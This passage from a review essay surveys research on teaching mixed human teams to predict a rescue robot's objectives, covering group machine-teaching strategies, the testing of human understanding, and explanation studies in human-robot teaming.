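Learners can end up with different policies because they disagree about what each action does or because they discount later rewards differently. In the shelter team, a volunteer who thinks the robot's tracks can't climb rubble will expect a detour every time, even if she knows all three weights. Someone who thinks the robot considers only its next move or two won't expect it to head for a distant charger. Learners may also describe the reward function using different features. Melo and Lopes show that this is harmless as long as each person's features can express the true reward function. The volunteer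 who has never heard of the charger has no feature for it and can't represent that function, so she would fail even in a lesson of her own.

Melo and Lopes offer two methods for mixed classes. SplitTeach shows the whole class every demonstration that suits all its members, then gives each person the rest individually. JointTeach looks for the single lesson that does the least total harm to the members' learning. The table gives average results from 100 runs of the toothbrushing task. Effort is the number of demonstrated actions divided by the number of situations in the task, and loss is how far the learners' policies fall short of the best ones.

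| Teaching | Effort, two learners | Loss, two learners | Effort, three learners | Loss, three learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lessons | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shared lesson designed for one of the learners | 0.3 | 3.9 or 17.0, depending on which | 0.3 | 5.2 or 11.0, depending on which |
| JointTeach | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| SplitTeach | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

SplitTeach seems the best choice here, but in another task, where the two learners had different best routes to the goal, it took as much effort as individual lessons. Both methods also require the teacher to know exactly how each learner understands the task. Melo and Lopes concede that this may be unrealistic, and it is unrealistic for a team of strangers who met that morning.

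The impossibility result matters less to the shelter team than it first appears. Melo and Lopes consider learners with different abilities who will do the task themselves. The shelter team is watching one robot, so the correct prediction is the same for everyone. If two members expect different routes because they disagree about the robot's tracks, at least one of them is wrong about the tracks, and a briefing can correct the mistake. Once everyone understands the task the same way, this obstacle to a shared lesson is gone. The remaining problem is how long the lesson takes when people learn at different speeds, which Jayaraman and colleagues study.

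### What a team believes

In their 2023 proposal, Jayaraman and colleagues extend Lee's particle filter from one learner to a group. All members see the same demonstrations and take the same tests. The software keeps a separate estimate of what each person believes, and can also keep an estimate for the team as a whole. It has two ways of combining the members' test answers:

**common belief: multiply together the likelihoods from all the members' answers**

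**joint belief: take the highest likelihood that any one member's answers give**

Common belief represents what every member believes, which is the area on the sphere of possible weights where the members' regions overlap. Joint belief represents what at least one member believes, which is the total area those regions cover.

Suppose the penalty for crossing a patch of rubble could be 1, 3 or 5, and the software starts by treating these values as equally likely. It tests three people on a patch with a two-step way round. The medic and the firefighter predict that the robot will take the detour, which implies that they think the penalty is more than 2. The schoolteacher predicts that it will cross, so he seems to think the penalty is less than 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, a penalty that fits a person's answer gets a likelihood of 0.8, and one that doesn't gets 0.2.

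| Cost of rubble | Medic | Firefighter | Schoolteacher | Product | Common belief | Highest | Joint belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.128 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.128 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

The belief columns come from dividing each product, or each highest value, by the total of its column. Common belief moves towards the majority's view, while joint belief stays where it started because every possible cost fits at least one person's answer.

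Common belief treats the members' answers as independent evidence, so if the firefighter had copied the medic, the software would count one opinion twice. In this example, the firefighter's and the schoolteacher's answers cancel out exactly, leaving the same figures as the medic's answer alone.

These three answers have no overlap, because no cost is both more and less than 2. In such cases, Jayaraman and colleagues make an exception, leaving out the conflicting member and using the region on which most of the team agrees. Without the schoolteacher, common belief in a cost of 1 falls from 0.11 to 0.03. The software labels this the belief of the whole team, but it now covers only two of the three people and excludes the schoolteacher, the one who needs help.

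### Whose mistake to correct

The software uses these estimates to choose what to show next. As in Lee's lessons for individuals, it draws possible beliefs from the estimate and looks for a demonstration that would correct the wrong ones. Jayaraman and colleagues' four strategies differ only in whose estimate the software draws from:

- **Lowest member:** the person who currently knows least about the robot's objectives.
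- **Highest member:** the person who currently knows most.
- **Common:** the team common belief.
- **Joint:** the team joint belief.

After each round, the software checks again who knows least and who knows most, so the person whose knowledge guides the lesson may change every few minutes.

In the simulation, the software draws eight possible beliefs at a time. Based on the three answers above, the schoolteacher is the lowest member, and either of the others could be the highest. The last column of the table gives the chance that none of eight independent draws has rubble costing 1, the only value on the list that explains the schoolteacher's mistake.

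| Strategy | Belief in a cost of 1, 3 and 5 | Chance that no draw matches the schoolteacher's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest member | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | under 0.1% |
| Highest member | 0.11, 0.44, 0.44 | 39% |
| Common, counting everyone | 0.11, 0.44, 0.44 | 39% |
| Common, leaving out the schoolteacher | 0.03, 0.48, 0.48 | 78% |
| Joint | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4% |

This affects which demonstrations the team sees. If most of the draws are 3 and 5, the useful demonstration is the robot crossing a patch of rubble with a four-step way round, because someone who put the penalty for rubble at 5 would expect a detour. The schoolteacher already expects the robot to cross, so he learns nothing from it. He needs to see the robot go two steps out of its way. The course moves on to the next fact only when every member has learned the present one, so he isn't left behind, but it may take longer to reach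 the demonstration that would help him.

A broad estimate like the joint belief also tends to produce more informative demonstrations. Each expected path that differs from the robot's puts another limit on the weights. Eight varied beliefs can lead to several expected paths and so several limits, while eight similar ones mostly lead to the same path and the same limit. Jayaraman and colleagues measured how much of the sphere the demonstrations did not rule out, and found that the joint strategy left the least and the highest-member strategy left the most.

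### Three hundred simulated teams

The 2024 simulation compared these four strategies with teaching the members one after another. Each team had three learners, with zero to three of them proficient and the rest novices. Each of the five teaching methods was run 15 times with each of the four kinds of team, for a total of 300 teams.

The simulated learners are also particle filters. A number called β sets how much of a learner's belief ends up on the side that fits a demonstration. Starting with no opinion, a typical novice puts about 70% of its belief there, and a typical proficient learner about 81%. Jayaraman and colleagues chose these values by finding which simulated learners best matched people in one of Lee's studies. To answer a test, a learner draws one set of weights from its filter and gives the path that follows from them, so even a learner that has mostly understood will sometimes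 answer wrongly.

Feedback raises β for as long as the lesson stays on the same fact. Feedback on a wrong answer raises it more than feedback on a right one, consistent with psychological research on how people learn from feedback. Each correction adds 0.056 to a novice's β, so two corrections raise it from 0.703 to 0.815, slightly above a proficient learner's starting value of 0.809. These teams were therefore less mixed than the labels "novice" and "proficient" suggest, and the members of a real team could easily differ more.

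An interaction period is one round of demonstrations, tests and feedback. The main results were:

| | Shared lesson, average of the four strategies | One member after another |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction periods | 7.67 | 17.13 |
| Average knowledge at the end | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Knowledge here is the share of a learner's belief that falls on weights leading to the robot's actual policy, averaged over the team, so a strong member can make up for a weak one. Jayaraman and colleagues expected in their proposal that individual teaching would produce the most knowledge. It produced slightly less than shared teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that quick learners get extra practice in a shared lesson, because they keep seeing demonstrations of a fact until everyone else has learned it.

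Among the shared lessons, the choice of strategy had no significant overall effect on how long the lesson took (p = 0.74) or how much the team knew afterwards (p = 0.16). Teams with more proficient learners, however, finished sooner and knew more.

The best strategy for increasing knowledge depended on the kind of team (p = 0.02). When Jayaraman and colleagues looked at each kind separately, they found significant differences between strategies only in teams of three novices and teams of three proficient learners. Following an individual member's belief worked better for the novices, and following a team belief worked better for the proficient learners. For the two kinds of mixed team, they report trends in the same directions but no significant differences.

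They nevertheless conclude that team-belief strategies accommodate diverse teams better. Their main evidence is that lesson length seemed to vary less between kinds of team under these strategies, especially the joint one, but this too was only a trend. Fifteen runs per combination is few for a simulation, where adding learners takes only computing time. A few thousand runs could show whether the pattern is real.

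The joint strategy's more informative demonstrations did not make its lessons significantly shorter either. They might be a drawback with people, who, unlike simulated learners, can get tired or lose track of a busy scene. Lee and colleagues' participants found surprising lessons more tiring.

Jayaraman and colleagues recommend that a robot start with any of the strategies, estimate how well the members are learning, and switch if necessary. This makes sense if the best strategy depends on the team, but they did not simulate a teacher that switches. The schoolteacher's example suggests one simple rule, which is to follow the lowest member whenever one member's answer conflicts with everyone else's.

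### How much time sharing saves

The most impressive result, 7.67 periods against 17.13, depends on teaching members one after another in the comparison condition. The 17.13 is therefore presumably the total for all three members, or about 5.7 periods each. If each person had a tablet, the three lessons could run at the same time.

A shared lesson has to wait for the slowest member at every fact, and the slowest member may be a different person each time. Suppose the team has three facts to learn, and each person finds a different one hard:

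| | Periods for fact 1 | Periods for fact 2 | Periods for fact 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Firefighter | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Schoolteacher | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Shared lesson | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Teaching these people in turn takes 15 periods, the shared lesson takes 9, and parallel lessons on separate tablets take 5. A shared lesson can't finish before parallel individual ones unless people learn faster from shared demonstrations than from ones chosen for them. In the simulation, parallel lessons would have taken somewhat longer than the average of 5.7 periods, because the team would have had to wait for its slowest member. Jayaraman and colleagues don't report how long that member took, so the saving from parallel lessons could be large or zero.

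Sharing a lesson also takes up more of the team's time than the headline figures suggest. Three people attending for 7.67 periods spend 23 person-periods, compared with 17.13 when they learn separately. While the medic has her own lesson, the other two can be putting up a wall. In Yeo and colleagues' formula, individual lessons become the better option once v, the weight on learners' time relative to the teacher's, is above about 4.8. That would be a high value if the teacher were a person with other work to do, but a tablet program's time has almost no value, so v could be far higher.

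A shared lesson still makes sense if the team has only one screen, or if the robot gives the demonstrations on a patch of real rubble. It also has an advantage that the calculations leave out. People who watch a lesson together know what their colleagues have seen, which helps a team of strangers coordinate. If the firefighter knows that everyone saw the robot cross a wide bank of debris, she can shout "it's coming over" and expect them to understand.

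A team could combine group and individual lessons by watching the first demonstrations together and then using their phones to correct individual mistakes. This would work like SplitTeach but wouldn't require knowing in advance what each person understands, since the test answers would show who needed more help.

### From simulated learners to people

The simulated learners suit their teacher unusually well. Both use the same kind of particle filter, and both treat a demonstration as a constraint on the same three weights. The learners don't update their beliefs after a test until they get feedback, and they learn at different rates, but they never misunderstand in a way the teacher's software can't represent. Real people may misunderstand in such ways, for instance if they don't know there is a charger. Jayaraman and colleagues also simulated only one task, so it is unclear whether the results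 would hold for a robot with more objectives.

The simulated learners also never talk to one another, but real colleagues almost certainly would. After the test on the two-step detour, the firefighter might tell the schoolteacher that the robot avoids rubble when the way round is short, and save him a round of demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that some cultures prefer large classes because students can learn from each other's mistakes. If teammates learn from each other in the same way, a shared lesson could work better with people than it did in the simulation. Joint belief would also be more useful in a team that talks, because it includes anything that even one member has understood and could pass on. But the team would have to recognise which member was right, and a confident volunteer with the wrong idea could persuade the other two.

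*Nonparametric Teaching for Multiple Learners* (2023) lets learners communicate by combining what each has learned with what all the others have learned. These learners are mathematical functions, each with its own target, such as one part of a picture. The shelter team's members all have the same target, and people don't share what they know by averaging it.

In 2023, Jayaraman and colleagues proposed an online study to test their strategies on people. Groups would learn about the delivery robot through one of the four strategies or through individual lessons. The target was 80% of perfect knowledge, which the researchers considered enough for this task. They also planned to ask participants about their workload, their comfort and how well they thought they understood the robot. In their 2024 paper, they again said they planned a study with people.

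No study seems to have tested the group lessons on human groups. Jayaraman, in *Research Statement*, describes the lessons and lists the simulation among his publications, but mentions no such test. He lists changing membership and people's influence on each other as unsolved problems. News from the HARP Lab, Admoni's group at Carnegie Mellon, doesn't announce a test either, as of spring 2026. In his 2026 thesis, Narayan gave all his participants the same demonstrations and tests, but each person learned alone, and the experiment compared different kinds of feedback.

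A future study comparing a shared lesson with individual ones should run all the individual lessons at the same time, on separate screens. Otherwise the shared lesson will do better largely because people in the comparison group have to wait their turn.

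## Whether passing a test shows understanding

Researchers usually test whether a person understands a robot by showing her a new environment, asking her to trace the route she expects, and comparing it with the route the robot would choose. A match shows that she can predict the robot in that environment. Whether she can predict it elsewhere depends on why she expected that route, which the match doesn't show.

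### The right path for the wrong reason

Suppose three members of the shelter team each predict what the robot will do at three obstacles:

| What the person believes | One patch, two extra steps to go round | One patch, four extra steps to go round | Three patches in a row, eight extra steps to go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot treats a patch of rubble as equal to three steps (correct) | goes round | crosses | goes round |
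| The robot's tracks can't climb rubble | goes round | goes round (wrong) | goes round |
| The robot never goes more than three steps out of its way | goes round | crosses | crosses (wrong) |

A test with only the two-step detour would give all three people full marks. The volunteer who thinks the tracks can't climb rubble also answers correctly about the three patches in a row, but his reason has nothing to do with the robot's objectives. If the way round took ten extra steps instead of eight, the robot would drive straight over the rubble, where he might be kneeling.

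People can also get the right answer by copying a similar demonstration. Lee suspects that some participants just recalled the latest demonstrations, because surprising demonstrations raised scores on hard tests but not on easy ones. Anyone who had worked out the weights precisely enough for the hard tests should have done well on both.

### Ways of scoring an answer

The simplest way to score a test is by the share of right answers. Lee and Narayan both count a route as right if it earns as much reward as the robot's own, even if the two routes differ. This is fair to the learner, but when the robot could go round a patch equally well on either side, a person can predict the wrong side, get full marks, and still end up standing in the robot's path.

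Regret gives partial credit by measuring how much more reward the robot would lose on the predicted route than on the best one. In the table, each wrong answer has a regret of 1 point, because going round the single patch loses 4 points when crossing it would lose 3, and crossing the three patches loses 9 when going round them would lose 8. The two people with wrong ideas therefore have the same regret as well as the same number of right answers. Yet one of them may kneel on debris that the robot is about to cross, while the other may stack panels on the clear ground where it makes its detour. The harm a mistake could do to the person may be very different from the reward the robot would lose.

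Lee also considered dividing regret by the reward of the best route. Driving through mud by mistake produced a regret of 0.64 on both a short trip and a longer one, but dividing gave 0.60 for the short trip and 0.43 for the longer one. Lee kept the undivided version because the person made the same mistake both times. Dividing would make more sense for measuring delay, since ten extra minutes matter more on a ten-minute trip than on a five-hour one.

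Researchers can also try to score the belief behind the answer. Lee treats everything a learner might still believe as a region on the sphere of possible weights, and measures how much of it overlaps with the region that gives the right path. Suppose a volunteer has seen the two-step detour and thinks crossing a patch of rubble could count as anything from 2 to 10 steps. The robot would cross the rubble rather than take a four-step detour only if crossing counted as 4 steps or fewer, so only a quarter of her range gives the right answer, which is to cross. Lee used this overlap to estimate how hard a test would be before anyone took it, and people tended to score lower and feel less confident on the tests predicted to be harder.

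Jayaraman and colleagues' knowledge score does much the same for the robot's whole policy. The software can look up what a simulated learner believes, but it has to infer a person's beliefs from their test answers, so a person's knowledge score combines a test result with assumptions about how people think. The answers of the volunteer who thinks the tracks can't climb rubble would look like those of someone who thinks the robot's objective heavily penalizes crossing it, so his score would be based on weights he doesn't have in mind.

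### Knowing the weights and knowing the route

Prediction is only one way to test understanding. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described four assessments. A person can describe the robot's objectives in their own words, pick out the features that matter, say which outcomes the robot would prefer, or show what they think is its best behaviour.

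In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of this kind on people, then used factor analysis to find which scores rose and fell together. The analysis pointed to two components: how closely a person's list of features and weights matched the robot's, and how closely the behaviour the person expected matched the robot's behaviour. This suggests that someone can do well on one but less well on the other.

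Lee's first closed-loop study illustrates the difference. Across its three groups, 111 of 202 people got the signs of all three weights right for the delivery task, and 107 of 200 did for the skateboard task. Random guessing would succeed only one time in eight, so people had learned something. But nearly half got at least one sign wrong, meaning they thought the robot sought something it avoids, or the reverse.

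The choice of measure may also help explain why telling people the weights worked better for Sanneman and Shah than for Lee. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah found this effective regardless of how many features the reward function had. They used several assessments, including some questions that people could answer from the list of weights they had just read, while Lee scored only the routes. They also found that people understood less and had a higher workload when there were more features. Apart from the weights, summaries that grouped details helped most, and in the more complex settings they also reduced workload.

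Written descriptions can reveal more than a multiple-choice question, and other researchers have used them too. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared the mental models that 124 people formed of a software agent under four conditions. On a disaster site, though, someone would have to read and judge the descriptions, and writing them would take time away from work such as building shelters.

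### Feeling sure

Asking people whether they understand is much quicker, but their answers are unreliable. In Lee's studies, people who saw only the weights felt more confident than those who had the full loop, but their predictions were worse. They rated their confidence before the final tests, and Lee suspects they would have been less confident afterwards. A team that stopped its lesson when everyone felt ready could easily stop too soon.

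Experts can be overconfident too. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. For each of 30 cases, participants judged whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow them.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half the sets of rules were valid, so someone who approved every set would have scored about 50%. Participants were especially likely to approve rules that allowed the robots to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have found one winning plan and stopped looking. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although people preferred the English. People who knew more about formal methods tended to score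 higher, but the 13 who knew most were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

These participants were checking rules and had not seen the robots at work, so their scores don't show how well people learn from demonstrations. But an operator who marks parts of a disaster site as off limits has a similar job, because she has to consider every route the robot could still take. A volunteer watching a robot can make the same mistake if she thinks of one reason for its detour and doesn't look for others.

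### Asking people for their reasons

Narayan asked people to explain their predictions in a thesis dated May 2025 and posted online in August 2026. The study used Lee's delivery and skateboard tasks, and all 39 participants saw the same demonstrations. The practice tests differed between three groups:

- **Control (14 people):** They traced the route they expected the robot to take.
- **Self-explanation (13 people):** They traced the route and wrote down their reasons.
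- **Erroneous examples (12 people):** They saw a wrong route and explained what was wrong with it, then traced the correct one and explained that too.

The wrong routes came from common mistakes in Lee's earlier data. One cut through mud when the robot would have gone round, which suggested that people thought the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two steps. Narayan borrowed the idea from mathematics teaching, where students who correct someone else's errors sometimes do better on a later test even if they do no better at first. Participants therefore took one final test straight after the lesson and another 24 to 36 hours later. Thirty returned for the later test.

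Narayan predicted that the erroneous-example group would get the most answers right, have the lowest regret, and best retain its scores on both measures. Narayan also expected people in this group to feel that the practice tests had taught them the most and to find the learning most taxing. The results supported none of these six hypotheses.

On the later test, the control group got fewer answers right than before, while the other two groups got more. The self-explanation group's regret fell most. But the changes in score did not differ statistically significantly between groups (p = 0.59 for right answers and 0.23 for regret). These results are too weak to support the abstract's statement that the findings suggest the exercises improve retention. Only eight people from the self-explanation group took the later test, so one or two of them could have produced much of the difference. Narayan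 estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and possibly 40.

The written explanations are the more useful part of the study. The self-explanation and erroneous-example groups produced 363 of them, which two people sorted into five types. On the 72 explanations that both of them read, they agreed 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.63, a moderate level. Narayan then classified each of the 25 participants by the type of explanation they gave most often:

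| Most common type of explanation | What it involved | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and trade-offs | Weighing a feature against something else, such as a recharge against a longer trip | 15 |
| Procedure | Restating the task, such as delivering the item | 4 |
| Level of understanding | Saying how confident or confused they were | 3 |
| Imitation | Referring to earlier examples: "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously" | 2 |
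| Other | None of these | 1 |

The 15 people who mostly wrote about costs and trade-offs tended to get more answers right and have lower regret than the rest on both the immediate and the later test, though the only person in the "other" group did better on some measures. Narayan doesn't report a significance test for this comparison, and the other groups are too small to say much about any one way of thinking.

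### Do people learn the way the model assumes?

Narayan argues that these explanations validate modelling people as inverse reinforcement learners. They partly support this, because most people who gave reasons thought about what the robot gained and lost, and few said they were just copying what they had seen.

However, the model also assumes that people narrow down the weights and then plan the best route. Someone who writes that mud costs too much may have done both, or she may just have noticed that the robot avoids mud. Narayan's category would include her either way. After seeing how many people got the signs of the weights wrong, Lee concluded that people probably don't do inverse reinforcement learning step by step as the software does.

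The study also doesn't show whether people think about costs when nobody asks them to explain their answers. The control group wrote no explanations to compare with those of the 25, and having to justify an answer may have made the 25 think harder about trade-offs. People who naturally think this way may also be better at these puzzles for other reasons, as Narayan acknowledges, so getting others to talk about costs might not improve their predictions.

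More generally, what people write may not show what they understand. Gombolay's *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* cites research showing that people's accounts of how they do a task can differ from what they actually do, and notes that experts may not think in rules they can put into words. A firefighter could know from long experience that the robot is about to cross a bank of debris and still give a poor explanation, and it would be a mistake to treat her as having failed.

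The model doesn't have to describe human thinking exactly to be useful, since Lee's full loop was based on it and reduced people's regret. But the ten participants who mostly gave other kinds of explanation are a reason for caution when teaching a mixed team. Jayaraman and colleagues' simulated novices reason the same way as their proficient learners and just learn less from each demonstration. If some real people copy examples or concentrate on the task instructions, more demonstrations chosen for an inverse reinforcement learner may not be the best way to help them.

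### Writing tests that catch wrong ideas

Research on how people learn concepts offers some help with designing better tests. Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, reviewed 35 papers on teaching between people and robots. They compared the methods with two theories from psychology. One of these, variation theory, concerns how people learn to tell what matters from incidental detail. It recommends four steps:

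1. **Repetition:** Everything stays the same.
2. **Contrast:** Only the thing the person is learning about changes.
3. **Generalisation:** That thing stays the same while everything else changes.
4. **Fusion:** Everything changes, as it does in real life.

None of the 35 papers followed the whole sequence. For the shelter robot, the contrast step could show how it would behave at the same patch if the penalty for rubble were 10 instead of 3. Ordinary demonstrations never show this because they include only what the robot actually does. Booth told Zewe (2022), in *How to help humans understand robots*, that "people also need to see negative examples to understand what the robot is not". Narayan's small study provided such examples in the form of erroneous ones and found no clear benefit. Booth planned to repeat some of the earlier experiments with lessons based on the theories to see whether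 people learned more.

The theory is about lessons, but the same pattern makes sense for tests. A tester could show two scenes that differ only in the detour around the rubble, which adds two steps in one and four in the other. People who copy the same demonstration both times will get one wrong. She could then keep the four-step detour but move the shelter, walls and rubble. Someone who had relied on how the scene looked would probably struggle, while someone who understood the trade-off should still be right.

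The variety of examples also affects how people judge a robot's abilities. Booth and colleagues describe a study by Sequeira and Gervasio, who found that people often base their view of what a robot can do on the first things they see. People overestimated or underestimated the robots' abilities when the examples varied too little, and became confused when they varied too much. A volunteer who first saw the shelter robot go around a patch of rubble may need to see it cross rubble more than once before she believes it can.

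### One score for a whole team

Even when a test works well for individuals, averaging its scores can give a misleading picture of a team. The simulated teams that shared a lesson reached an average knowledge score of 0.64. Three people could average 0.64 by each scoring 0.64, or by scoring 0.90, 0.90 and 0.12. In the second case, one member knows almost nothing about the robot's objectives, and that person may be the one clearing debris in its path.

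Reporting each team's lowest score would reveal this difference, since the lowest score is 0.64 for the first team and 0.12 for the second. But the lowest score on a short test depends heavily on luck. Suppose three people would each get 64% of questions right in the long run. If they take a six-question test, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of them gets two or fewer right. The team leader might then conclude that this person needs more help than the others, even though all three understand the robot equally well.

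Another option is to give more weight to people who work closest to the robot. Suppose the medic accounts for half of the time that team members spend near it, the schoolteacher for 40% and the firefighter for 10%. If the schoolteacher scores 0.12 and the others score 0.90, the weighted average is 0.59. This is only slightly lower than the ordinary average, even though the schoolteacher is often in the robot's way and barely understands it. If he moves to the far side of the site and his share falls to 5%, the team's score rises to 0.86 without anyone having learned anything. The team is safer while he stays there, but the risk returns if someone calls him back to help lift a beam.

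A sensible rule would be to require a minimum score from everyone who works where the robot drives, so that one person's high score can't make up for another's low one. For some facts, it may be enough that one person knows. A medic who knows that the robot will stop to recharge can warn everyone waiting for supplies. But she can warn a schoolteacher kneeling on the debris that the robot is coming only if she is nearby and sees it.

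The leader would also benefit from knowing what each person got wrong. The leader could use a note such as "He thinks the robot never crosses rubble" to decide what to teach the schoolteacher and where to keep him in the meantime, but couldn't decide either from a score of 0.12.

### How much testing there is time for

In Lee's delivery task, people typically went through 11 demonstrations and tests, followed by six final tests. If each took a minute, they would take 17 minutes in total. A team might have time for that while waiting for equipment, but not while someone is trapped.

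Well-chosen questions can shorten the test. If someone correctly predicts that the robot will cross one patch to avoid a four-step detour, but will take an eight-step detour to avoid three patches in a row, they are answering as if crossing each patch is as bad as taking between about 2.7 and 4 extra steps. Anyone whose belief falls in that range would also get the two-step detour right, so the test doesn't need to ask about it.

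However, two questions are too few to rule out luck. Someone who guesses whether the robot will cross or go round has a one in four chance of getting both right. If everyone in a team of three guesses, the chance that at least one passes is 58%. With four questions, that falls to 18%.

Testing gets harder as the list of objectives grows. Three objectives form three pairs, but ten form 45, and a team can't test every trade-off. It would make sense to test first for mistakes that could put someone in the robot's path. A medic who is wrong about the charger, by contrast, will find out when her blankets arrive late, which is usually harmless.

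The team could also do some testing while it works. Before the robot sets off, the operator could radio the person nearest its route and ask which way the robot will go. This would take a few seconds and use the actual rubble instead of a picture on a screen. If the answer was wrong, the operator could hold the robot back until the person had moved.

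## Whether understanding makes a team better and safer

An operator who holds the robot back until a volunteer can say which way it will go assumes that people are safer beside a robot they can predict. The case for teaching a whole team the robot's objectives assumes that better predictions improve coordination, and that better coordination reduces accidents. People who can predict the robot should coordinate better because they will keep materials off its route and won't stand waiting for a delivery that is going to be late.

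Either step could fail. The volunteer with the panels may know about the robot's detour but forget it while lifting something heavy. Or he may remember it and work closer to the robot than before, because he feels sure of its route.

Researchers have tested whether people can learn to predict what a robot will do much more than whether this makes a team safer. Lee and colleagues showed that lessons improve people's predictions, but their participants had no work of their own to coordinate with the robot's. Participants in the pilot on shared rewards did, but there were only 12 of them. Several larger experiments have tested whether explanations help people work with a machine, with mixed results. None of the studies described here measured injuries or near misses, so the link to safety rests on reasoning alone.

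### Reading explanations while building a house

Paleja and colleagues tested prediction and teamwork separately in the building game Minecraft. A software teammate gathered materials and made some of the parts for a house, but only the person could build. The researchers compared three displays. One gave no explanation, one described the teammate's current decision in a short phrase, and one showed its policy as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

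In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted to ask multiple-choice questions about what was happening, what the teammate based its decisions on and what it would do next. In the second, 30 people aged 18 to 23 built the house themselves, first alone and then once with each display. The researchers divided them into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices" based on their solo building times.

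| Compared with no explanation | Short phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the teammate's decisions | better | better |
| Predicting its next action | no significant gain | better |
| Novices' building time | faster | no significant gain |
| Experts' building time | slower (both kinds of explanation combined) | slower (both kinds combined) |

Only the decision tree significantly improved predictions, but it did not make anyone build faster. This is probably because people in the first experiment only had to watch, while a builder had to stop to read the tree but could take in a short phrase at a glance.

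Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already expected a helpful teammate to behave roughly as this one did, so the display only distracted them. In support of this, experts who also saw how the teammate interpreted their actions took longer than those who saw only how it chose its own.

The split between novices and experts is tentative, because the researchers drew the line after they saw two clusters in the building times, and each group was small. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, so even the novices knew the controls. A schoolteacher who has never worked beside a robot might gain more from a short phrase than these novices did, or might be too busy to read it.

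### What the split means for a mixed team

Jayaraman and colleagues call people "proficient" if they learn quickly from demonstrations, which is different from being quick at the job, as the Minecraft experts were. An experienced firefighter might need more lessons about the robot beforehand and fewer messages about it while she works.

Whether messages help a mixed team then depends on who would finish last without them. Suppose short phrases save the schoolteacher two minutes on a job but slow the medic and the firefighter by one minute each. If the schoolteacher's job would have taken 12 minutes and the others' jobs 8 minutes each, the team now finishes in 10 minutes instead of 12. If the firefighter has the 12-minute job instead, the team finishes in 13.

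People who can switch the robot's messages off may misjudge whether the messages help them. Participants in Paleja and colleagues' study rated the teammate with the decision tree as more intelligent and easier to work with than the one without explanations. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, although the experts built more slowly when they had explanations. A team leader would do better to watch how people work with the messages on and off than to ask which they prefer. The robot would also have to send messages to each person separately, since a loudspeaker would interrupt everyone.

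### Changing the policy as well as seeing it

An explanation doesn't help the medic who understands the robot's detour to the charger and objects to it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested letting people change their software partner's policy themselves. Fifty people each played Overcooked with the partner, in a version where two cooks make and deliver soup. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass each other ingredients. In the other, they could work separately, but they earned more for soups that combined ingredients, and those soups were easier to make together.

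Each person played four rounds in each kitchen, with one of five kinds of partner:

- **Editable:** Between rounds, the person saw the partner's policy as a decision tree and could rewrite it, with no time limit.
- **Self-adjusting:** The partner retrained for five minutes on recent play, and the person then saw its tree.
- **Visible:** The person saw the tree but couldn't change it.
- **Hidden:** The partner had the same policy as the visible one, but the person never saw it.
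- **Opaque:** The partner ran on a neural network trained with many simulated cooks, and had no readable policy.

Seeing the policy without being able to change it had no measurable benefit in either kitchen. In the second kitchen, people who could edit the policy scored higher than people who could only look at it, but editing gave no significant advantage in the first.

The opaque partner produced the best results, beating all four others in the first kitchen and all but the editable one in the second. But it was also more capable to begin with. When paired with a simulated teammate before the experiment, it averaged 403 points in the first kitchen, compared with the decision tree's 315, and 295 points in the second, compared with 171. The results therefore don't show that people work better with a partner they can't understand, though a capable robot that people don't understand may help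 a team more than a less capable one that they do.

The trees were also tiny, with two possible outcomes in one kitchen and three in the other. People could probably work out most of such a policy by playing, so they learned little from seeing it. The shelter robot's behaviour is harder to learn by watching.

People who already knew about decision trees improved more over the four rounds in the second kitchen, and opinions of the editing screen ranged from poor to good. So in a mixed team, editing would suit some members much better than others. One member's change could also harm another, a problem that doesn't arise in a two-player game. For example, if the medic stops the robot from recharging so often, it may run out of power on its way to the firefighter. A rescue team would probably want one person, such as the operator, to make the changes and announce them.

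### Explanations in simulated rescues

Experiments at Delft University of Technology resemble rescue work more closely, although they too take place on a screen. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) asked 72 people to work with a simulated robot called RescueBot. They had ten minutes to search a map for eight injured victims and bring them to safety in a set order. Most participants were aged 25 to 34 and had a university degree.

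Each participant did two versions of the task. In the divided version, the person and the robot each had four victims to collect and could work almost independently. In the shared version, they had to collect all eight together, and the robot couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls. Verhagen and colleagues paused each version twice to test participants' awareness of the robot, and afterwards asked them to rate their workload from 0 to 100.

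| What the robot reported | Awareness, divided task | Awareness, shared task | Workload, divided task | Workload, shared task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only requests for help | 18% | 56% | 39 | 45 |
| What it was doing and had found | 42% | 59% | 35 | 39 |
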